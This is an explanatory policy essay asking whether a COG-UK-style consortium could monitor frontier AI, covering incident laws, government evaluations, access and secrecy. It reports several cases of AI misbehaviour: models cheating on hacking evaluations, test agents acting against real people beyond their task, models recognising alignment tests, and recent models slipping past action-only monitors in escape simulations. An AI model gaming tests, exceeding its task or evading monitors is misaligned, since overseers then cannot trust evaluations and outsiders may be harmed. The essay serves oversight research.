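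The hardest models to monitor are those with open weights, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, and the developer doesn't receive records of what people do with them. AISI and CAISSI have tested some of these models together, including the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. But in July 2026 AISI estimated that two recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Abilities that companies can monitor in their closed models today may therefore be available next year in open models, where nobody can monitor how they are used.

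### Reporting incidents

California was the first US state to require frontier AI developers to report serious incidents. Its law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect at about the same time. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) set out the main duties:

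| Rule | Starts | What developers must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Pay for annual independent audits, from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is a small sum for such a company, so the threat to its reputation may matter more. Illinois's law is the first state law to require independent audits, which could uncover problems that a company missed or preferred not to report.

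The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. SB 53 covers deaths or injuries that result from a stolen model or from a developer losing control of one. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring. Officials need to hear about these events, but most fraud, bad medical advice and faulty software would fall outside the definition, however common they became. The 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

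Companies and governments made a looser promise in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines. An alert system can be useful without everyone in it, but the United States and China, where most frontier models come from, didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta, two of the largest developers.

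Some of the most informative reports so far have been voluntary, including one from AISI about its own testing. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations, which was not part of their task. The agents had internet access to give them the same tools as a real attacker. The incident was one of several across the industry. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened internet access, and began to monitor tests as they ran. AISI resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. Its openness helped others who run such tests, but the pause meant that one of the world's main testers did less testing for several weeks.

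### Consortia, panels and networks

Several countries already have groups that combine state bodies with universities or outside experts. The largest by membership is probably the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up in 2023 and which brought together more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members, and gave it a broader purpose that includes promoting American AI. At the end of July NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests there had been a lull.

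Each member of NIST's AI Consortium signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. The contract must name every participant, and a new person can't start until NIST returns a signed amendment. It also limits members to a fixed public statement about the consortium, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. Six task groups work on matters such as draft testing standards, templates for documenting models, and ways to measure chemical and biological risks. The consortium doesn't monitor AI or evaluate commercial products, but it could improve the methods that others use to monitor AI.

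France took a different approach in January 2025 when it launched INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI and making it secure. INESIA coordinates existing organisations, including the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory, without being a new legal entity. Using existing organisations saved the time needed to found an institution, and the members could keep their own staff and equipment.

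Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The National Research Council leads projects that the government chooses, while CIFAR, a research organisation, runs a separate programme in which researchers propose the projects. CIFAR's programme lets university scientists contribute to public work on AI safety, but research grants usually take months or years to produce papers, so it is better suited to developing new tests than to warning ministers about a particular model.

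The European Union has given outside scientists a more direct role. Under Article 90 of its AI Act, a panel of independent experts can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information it needs for its work. None of this depends on a company's goodwill, which is an advantage over the British arrangement. But the panel needs grounds for suspicion before it can raise an alert, and companies hold much of the relevant evidence.

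National institutes also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 its members published a joint test of AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. They met in Seoul a year later to work on best practice. Shared methods make results from different countries easier to compare, but the network can't require a developer to hand over a model.

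### How fast does monitoring have to be?

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

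With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in *t* months. The table applies this to some of the delays in present monitoring:

| Delay | Example | Growth in time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 hours | New York's reporting deadline | 2% |
| 6 days | AISI's findings on Mythos | 4% |
| 15 days | California's reporting deadline | 10% |
| 1 year | Time between audits in Illinois | 10-fold |

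The reporting deadlines and AISI's work on Mythos look quick enough by this standard, but annual audits don't. Making new rules takes even longer. The Illinois law's audit requirement begins at the start of 2028, about 18 months after the law's signing in July 2026. If the trend continued, time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time.

The time horizon is only a rough guide to how quickly risks change. Software tasks with clear right answers are easier to score than most work, and a model that can work alone for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. METR's estimate has some support from AISI, which found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has also been doubling every few months, at an increasing pace.

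At the growth rate scientists estimated in December 2020, the odds that a coronavirus case was the Alpha variant doubled about every ten days. But Alpha had to spread from person to person, and officials could watch its share of cases rise. A new AI model can reach all its users on the day it is released, so the most useful time to learn what it can do is before release.

### What the monitors don't see

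Outside testers know little about how developers build their models. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers aren't told how the top models are trained. This is becoming a bigger problem because a model can be risky before anyone outside the company can use it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them. AISI wants to help the industry agree on better practices but isn't trying to make them compulsory.

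METR's assessment at Anthropic shows how much remains hidden from the public even when an evaluator has inside access. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. It let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason to withhold it, and the agreement let METR say openly that important evidence was missing. But much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where a second opinion would be most valuable.

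The tests also have weaknesses. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model cheats when it reaches the goal in a way the test's designers didn't intend, which can make it look more skilled than it is. Tests can also make models look weaker than they are, because evaluators usually limit how much computing power an agent can use on a task. AISI found that raising the limit changes the results, including how fast the best models seem to be improving. An attacker with plenty of money could get better results from a model than its published score suggests.

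Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When AISI examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's reasoning raised the possibility in 96% of cases that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). This makes good results harder to interpret, because testers can't easily observe what the model would do without that suspicion. It doesn't prove that the model behaved better than it would have in real use.

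Watching models in use could make up for some of these problems, but that is getting harder too. In May 2026 AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to examine how well oversight would work as models improved. By December the institute had evidence from its own tests, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor has less to read. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulations where AISI told models to escape from a weakly secured environment, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older ones did. AISI's *How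 AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from existing monitoring. AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy is sensible, since nobody should publish a working method for extracting an anthrax recipe from a model. But a testing framework also contains rules, and outsiders who can't see them can't judge whether a model that passed faced a demanding test.

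Finally, most of this work focuses on the most serious dangers. Tests under the US framework cover hacking, California's law covers catastrophes and a few other severe events, and much of AISI's work is on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Less dramatic harms, such as fraud or job losses, could affect far more people. AISI has done some work on these, including a method for measuring how much AI helps fraudsters and a pilot study of productivity with the government's Future of Work Unit. These studies measure what AI could do in a controlled setting. To find out how much harm it is doing, officials would need regular data from the companies whose models people use, and from the banks, employers and police forces that see the results.

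## Could a consortium like COG-UK monitor AI?

A consortium of universities and state bodies could probably do a good job of testing publicly available AI models, especially those with open weights. It would be much less help in monitoring models that companies haven't released, because it would have no right to see them.

### Proposals for public monitoring

While COG-UK was still running, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed something close to an AI version of it in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that AI kept surprising governments, partly because governments learned about it by occasionally convening experts, which was too slow. They wanted governments to measure AI continuously, as they already measure inflation and traffic. One option they suggested was a network of experts from government and academia, with a central team to coordinate them and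 combine their results. Government would set the objectives and keep the main datasets and tools, while outside researchers did part of the work.

They thought the plan could easily fail if a government created a "measurement body" with no real connection to policymakers. To prevent this, they recommended starting with small pilot projects, each meeting a need that particular officials already had. COG-UK had this kind of connection from the start, because the public health agencies sat on its steering committee and used its results.

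Whittlestone and Clark also give an example of how universities and the state can divide the work. In 2018 a small, one-off test by a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial facial recognition systems performed less consistently for some genders and skin types. A year later, the US standards body NIST measured the problem on a large scale. It tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. Gender Shades had built on an earlier NIST dataset.

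The United States already has a university-based coalition for testing AI, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) at Virginia State University. Its members come from academia, industry and government. According to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), FRAME is building shared infrastructure for large trials of how AI systems behave with real users. If its industry members include developers of the systems it tests, it will have a conflict of interest that COG-UK never faced.

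Writers on emergency preparedness pay more attention to how officials get information from inside AI companies. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) draw on fields such as pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism. They recommend that the US government place resident inspectors in AI companies, as it does at nuclear plants, and regularly interview company staff. They also recommend a hotline, an emergency response unit and regular drills.

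*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to work out which abilities would be useful in many different AI crises, rather than prepare for the most likely one. The paper draws this lesson from COVID-19. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

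In their pilot study, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules for setting priorities. But when the researchers counted only actions that could decide the outcome of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while restricting a model's deployment did so in 32%. These results are tentative, since the team had rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, but they fit the experience with Alpha, when COG-UK could tell ministers what was happening but only restrictions could slow the variant.

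### Matching COG-UK's steps to AI

These proposals don't use COG-UK as a template, so matching its steps to AI is a matter of interpretation. Some steps match better than others:

| COG-UK | AI equivalent | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive sample | Access to a model, usage data or an incident report | Companies control most of these |
| Metadata | The model's version and settings, or the details of an incident | Small changes in settings can change a test result |
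| Sequencing | A standard test | Experts disagree about what to test and how |
| CLIMB-COVID | A shared, secure platform for results | Some results are dangerous in themselves |
| Report to SAGE | A briefing for ministers | It is less clear which department should respond |

COG-UK required very few facts about each sample, and an AI consortium could do the same. For each test, it would need the exact version of the model, whether the developer's safeguards were on, which tools the model could use, how many attempts it had and how much computing power the testers allowed. Without these facts, nobody could tell whether two laboratories had found a real difference between models or had just tested them differently.

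Some of the software for a shared platform already exists. AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) praises the institute for this because it lets other countries share its methods. An AI consortium would still need a secure place to pool results, which COG-UK got by adapting CLIMB.

COG-UK needed samples from all over the country because different lineages were spreading in different places. But a given version of an AI model is the same in Glasgow as in Cardiff, so one good laboratory can test it for everyone. How people use AI and what goes wrong do vary from place to place. A network of local sites like COG-UK's would therefore be more useful for collecting reports of harm from hospitals, schools and banks than for testing models.

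### A suspicious model, day by day

A case from July 2026 gives a realistic timetable. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. A joint assessment of its hacking abilities by AISI and its American counterpart appeared on the 23rd, as CAISI (2026) records. (CAISI was the name of the American centre before it became CAISSI.)

The two institutes used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. Its 41 tasks require a model to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack. The leading models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. But Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated 32-step network attack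 in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

Now suppose a company releases an invented model, Heron, on the same timetable, and a user posts evidence that it is unusually good at breaking into hospital computer systems. With a consortium in place, the response might look like this:

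| Day | Who acts | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Coordinating team at AISI | Buys access to Heron and alerts the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) |
| 1 | AISI and three university teams | Agree on settings and start the same set of tests |
| 3 | Coordinating team | Compares the results, warns the NCSC and the responsible minister, and asks the company to delay publishing the weights |
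| 7 | Committee of outside experts and officials | Judges how serious the risk is and briefs ministers, including the health secretary |
| 11 | The company | Publishes the weights, unless it has agreed to wait |
| 12–17 | University teams | Run Heron on their own computers, remove its safeguards and test it again |
| 18 | Coordinating team | Updates ministers and publishes a summary without usable attack methods |

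The warning on day 3 is the most important step because it comes eight days before the company publishes the weights. In that time the NCSC could tell hospitals which weaknesses to fix first. After day 11 nobody could recall the model or monitor every copy. The first warning would have to be rough, like the note on Alpha, and the testers would have to state how confident they were.

The consortium might not be much faster than the state institutes, which took only a week to report on Kimi K3. They have taken longer on other models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 22 days after that model's release, though it is longer and covers more than hacking. Extra teams would help more by widening the range of tests. The institutes ran only some tests on Kimi K3, because of how its developer hosted it, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench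 alone. With more teams, one could have examined biological risks while others worked on hacking, although the hosting problem would have limited them too.

The timetable also depends on everyone already knowing whom to tell. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a similar route for the United States, where anyone who discovered a dangerous ability would report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator would alert the agencies that could defend against it, preferably before the ability became public. According to the proposal, no agency is clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, such as models that act autonomously or deceive people.

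Officials can practise for this in table-top exercises like those that RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila developed for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In these exercises, 15 to 20 officials at a time played cabinet ministers in a simulated AI crisis (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). A consortium could use such exercises to check whether ministers understood its briefings.

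If Heron were a closed model that its developer hadn't released, the university teams couldn't start. AISI could test Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it early access, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains.

### What universities could add

Much of the skill needed to monitor AI is already outside government. Two state institutes relied on a university's test for one of their most urgent assessments. They would also find it hard to employ specialists in every field that AI might affect. A consortium could call on a virologist for one model and an expert in bank fraud for the next. COG-UK similarly benefited from people whom Public Health England could not have hired.

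Pooling results would also help testers find rare abilities. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 10% of attempts, as Kimi K3 did on the simulated network. The chance that it fails every time in ten attempts is:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

A single team making ten attempts would have a 35% chance of missing the ability. Five teams pooling fifty attempts would have a chance of about 0.5% (0.9^50). These figures hold only if the attempts are independent and the model's true success rate is 10%, a rate that is uncertain after one success in ten attempts.

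However, one laboratory could make all fifty attempts itself fairly cheaply. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one run of the network attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even at the highest price, fifty runs would cost about $4,250. Pooling is therefore less of an advantage than it was for COG-UK, which could not get more samples from a region just by paying for them. Having five teams would mainly help because they might try different methods, and one might find an ability the others had missed.

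Low costs would also make it easy for a university to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that training a frontier model now costs more than academic groups can afford, but testing an existing one is much cheaper.

A network would have spare capacity in an emergency. When AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests in August 2026, there was no obvious substitute. University teams with the right security could have run some of them. These teams could also help when several important models come out in the same month.

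Universities also depend less than AISI on developers' goodwill. AISI needs that goodwill to see unreleased models, which gives it a reason to avoid offending the companies. A university can buy access to a public model, or download an open one, without needing a favour from the developer.

### Who holds the samples?

The most serious objection is that COG-UK got its samples from hospitals and public laboratories, many of them state-run, while private companies own most frontier models. COG-UK had trouble collecting swabs, but no laboratory had a commercial reason to hide them. An AI developer may lose money if testers find a problem shortly before a release.

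Outside testers who get early access often have too little time to use it well. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Outside testers had about one week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

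Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model:

- **Black-box access** lets testers send questions and see the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning.
- **Grey-box access** adds some of the model's internal data and lets testers train it further, which can bring out hidden abilities.
- **White-box access** lets testers examine and change the model's internal workings.

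Ordinary customers have less than full black-box access, because they see the model only after release and usually with safeguards that hide some of its abilities. Whittlestone and Clark still said governments should test what a normal customer could buy and not seek privileged access to companies' information. Clark worked at Anthropic, so his employer could benefit from this limit, but it also made the proposal easier to adopt. The proposal now looks too modest, because a closed model can reach all its users on the day of its release.

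Parliament could give testers a legal right of access. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. The report recommended emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. A similar power for routine testing would help a consortium more, because the consortium could use it before a crisis. But a British law would be hard to enforce against a company with no business in the UK, and the US government might object to American companies sharing their newest models.

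A legal right of access wouldn't require companies to hand over their weights. Testers can do some grey-box and white-box work through a controlled connection while the model stays on the developer's servers. COG-UK protected its unpublished data in a similar way.

A consortium could instead concentrate on open models, which it can examine fully without anyone's permission. It would learn about new abilities months late, because open models trail closed ones. The work would still be useful, because developers permanently lose control of a model when they publish its weights. For closed models, a consortium would still depend on the law or on AISI's agreements with developers.

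### A genome is easier to agree on than a test

AI testers can reach different conclusions about the same model, whereas two competent laboratories that sequence the same good sample should get almost the same genome. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the American centre's estimate that the Chinese model was eight months behind the leading American ones. AISI found that on short hacking tasks the model matched a closed one released five months earlier. On the simulated network attack, it did worse than a model that was seven months older and hadn't been among the best at hacking.

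These results are compatible, because the American figure covers abilities in general and AISI's cover only hacking. But a minister who asked how far behind DeepSeek was could reasonably be told "five months", "eight months" or "it depends". All the tests could also miss something. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments should track AI's abilities, concedes that standard tests often fail to capture the important ones.

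A consortium could deal with this better than a single institute. Its teams could run one agreed set of tests in the same way and then try their own methods, so that ministers could see how much the results depended on the test. COG-UK did something similar when it let laboratories use different machines but standardised the files they uploaded. Viruses and AI also differ less at the last step, which is deciding how serious a finding is. Scientists agreed on Alpha's genome, but deciding that Alpha was a variant of concern took further evidence and a committee's judgement.

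Unlike a virus, an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. For this reason, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls compulsory testing necessary but not sufficient.

### People, computing and company money

COG-UK's volunteers gave their time during a national emergency while their universities kept paying them. AI researchers would be less likely to do this for routine tests, and companies can offer the best of them far higher salaries than universities can. The state would have to pay for their time, for example by funding secondments of a few months to a year. Peacock was on secondment to Public Health England when she started COG-UK. To use invented figures, 50 researchers at £100,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost £5 million a year, or about 8% of AISI's annual funding. This suggests that the government could afford such a network,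 provided enough people would accept the salaries.

Computing could cost more than the price of a single run suggests. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, highlighted AISI's finding that Mythos Preview got better results the more computing the testers paid for. A team with a small budget could therefore wrongly conclude that a model was safe. Running the largest open models privately also requires expensive hardware. The consortium could set a minimum budget for each test and share a central pool of computing so that poorer universities could meet it.

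Company money is a more awkward problem. *After the Award* (2026) lists several schemes through which Anthropic and OpenAI give academic researchers access to their models. These help people who couldn't otherwise afford the work, but a researcher who relies on free access may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company providing it. Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that, if governments didn't build their own monitoring, companies would fund measurement that suited their commercial interests. A consortium could reduce the risk by buying access with public money, disclosing who funds its members, and barring members from testing their funders' models. But if these rules were too strict, it might struggle to find enough experts.

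### Secrecy and misuse

COG-UK could publish a genome without much danger, but an AI tester might find a working attack or a way to get a weapon recipe out of a model. Giving hundreds of people access to such results would be reckless. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers could leak a company's secrets, misuse a model whose safeguards are off, or carry knowledge from one developer to another. They suggest expiring accounts, logs of each tester's activity, background checks, secure rooms, and access limited to what each person's task requires. A consortium could let most of its members run harmless tests and give only a small, vetted group access to dangerous ones, similar to COG-UK's separate levels of data access. Outsiders would then have to take the most alarming findings partly on trust.

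### How would it compare with other arrangements?

The main alternatives are a central state institute such as AISI, private auditors, and a legal duty on companies to report. The entries here are broad judgements:

| | Speed | Access | Independence | Durability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid consortium | Days, for public models | Poor before release | Good if public money pays for it | Weak without long-term funding |
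| State institute | Days | Good when companies cooperate | Depends on ministers and on companies' goodwill | Good while it has political support |
| Private auditors | Weeks to months | Potentially very good | Weak if companies choose and pay them | Good if the law requires audits |
| Mandatory company reporting | Hours or days after discovery | Companies already have the evidence | Weak unless officials can investigate | Good while the law stands |

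A state institute is the better choice for permanent work. It can employ vetted staff, sign agreements with developers and repeat the same tests for years. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* could compare the model with others because the institute had tracked hacking abilities since 2023. COG-UK lasted three years, and a consortium on short grants might lose its people just as its records became useful. A report by the American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends making the US centre the lead agency on AI risks and funding it properly. A state institute can also bring in outside help. According to NIST, the US centre did this when it signed a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined.

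Auditors may see more than either, because a company can show them confidential documents under contract. But audits take time, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Auditors are better suited to checking whether a company follows its own safety rules than to warning ministers about a model released last week.

No amount of university testing can replace a duty to report, because only the company can report a problem that nobody outside has seen. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give companies 24 hours after discovering an incident to notify the government. Before releasing a model, a company would have to explain why the model didn't threaten national security, and anything that weakened this argument would count as an incident. This definition is much broader than those in current American state laws. Mackenzie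 Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI says that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that officials must also be able to investigate serious incidents.

AISI is strong largely where the consortium is weak, so the most promising arrangement is a network attached to the institute rather than a separate body. AISI would provide the coordinating team, the secure platform and the contacts with developers and ministers. Universities would provide specialists, extra capacity and second opinions. Whittlestone and Clark described a similar network with a central team. To protect the network's independence, the universities would need the right to publish results on public models without AISI's permission, except for details that could help an attacker.

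### Which job suits it best?

The three main jobs in AI monitoring are testing new models, watching models in use and investigating incidents. A consortium is best suited to testing and should start with open models, which it could get without a new law. It could share the work among laboratories and check one team's results against another's. A pilot could begin with a few universities and one official user, such as the NCSC, which would fit Whittlestone and Clark's advice to start small.

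A consortium like COG-UK is least suited to monitoring models in use, because the records are on companies' computers and contain private conversations. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) found that civil society groups with limited capacity were doing most of the public monitoring of AI after release. It argues that governments should take the lead, since they are better placed to get information from different sources and connect it to decisions about risk. University researchers could analyse anonymous samples of the records, but only after the government had obtained them.

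Investigating incidents looks the most like epidemiology, and academics could contribute a lot to the analysis. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a count of incidents mixes up three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

If use of an AI doubles and journalists report twice as large a share of its harms, the number of reported harms quadruples even though the AI is no more dangerous. COVID-19 case counts had a similar weakness, since they rose when more people took tests.

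*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies some methods from epidemiology to AI, including corrections for late reports and models that separate a sudden surge in harm from the normal level. The paper describes estimates of AI use as imperfect.

The data are too poor for these methods to work well yet. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections, relies on news reports and voluntary submissions. When Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched it for American chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that those 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of these must have come from three entries that each described many cases, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. One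 company's decision to release a figure can therefore greatly change how large a problem appears.

ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has called for a national system for reporting AI incidents in the UK, and warned that the department responsible for AI lacked a central, up-to-date picture of them. COG-UK relied on mass testing by others to find infected people whose viruses it could sequence. An incident reporting system would similarly give analysts incidents to study.
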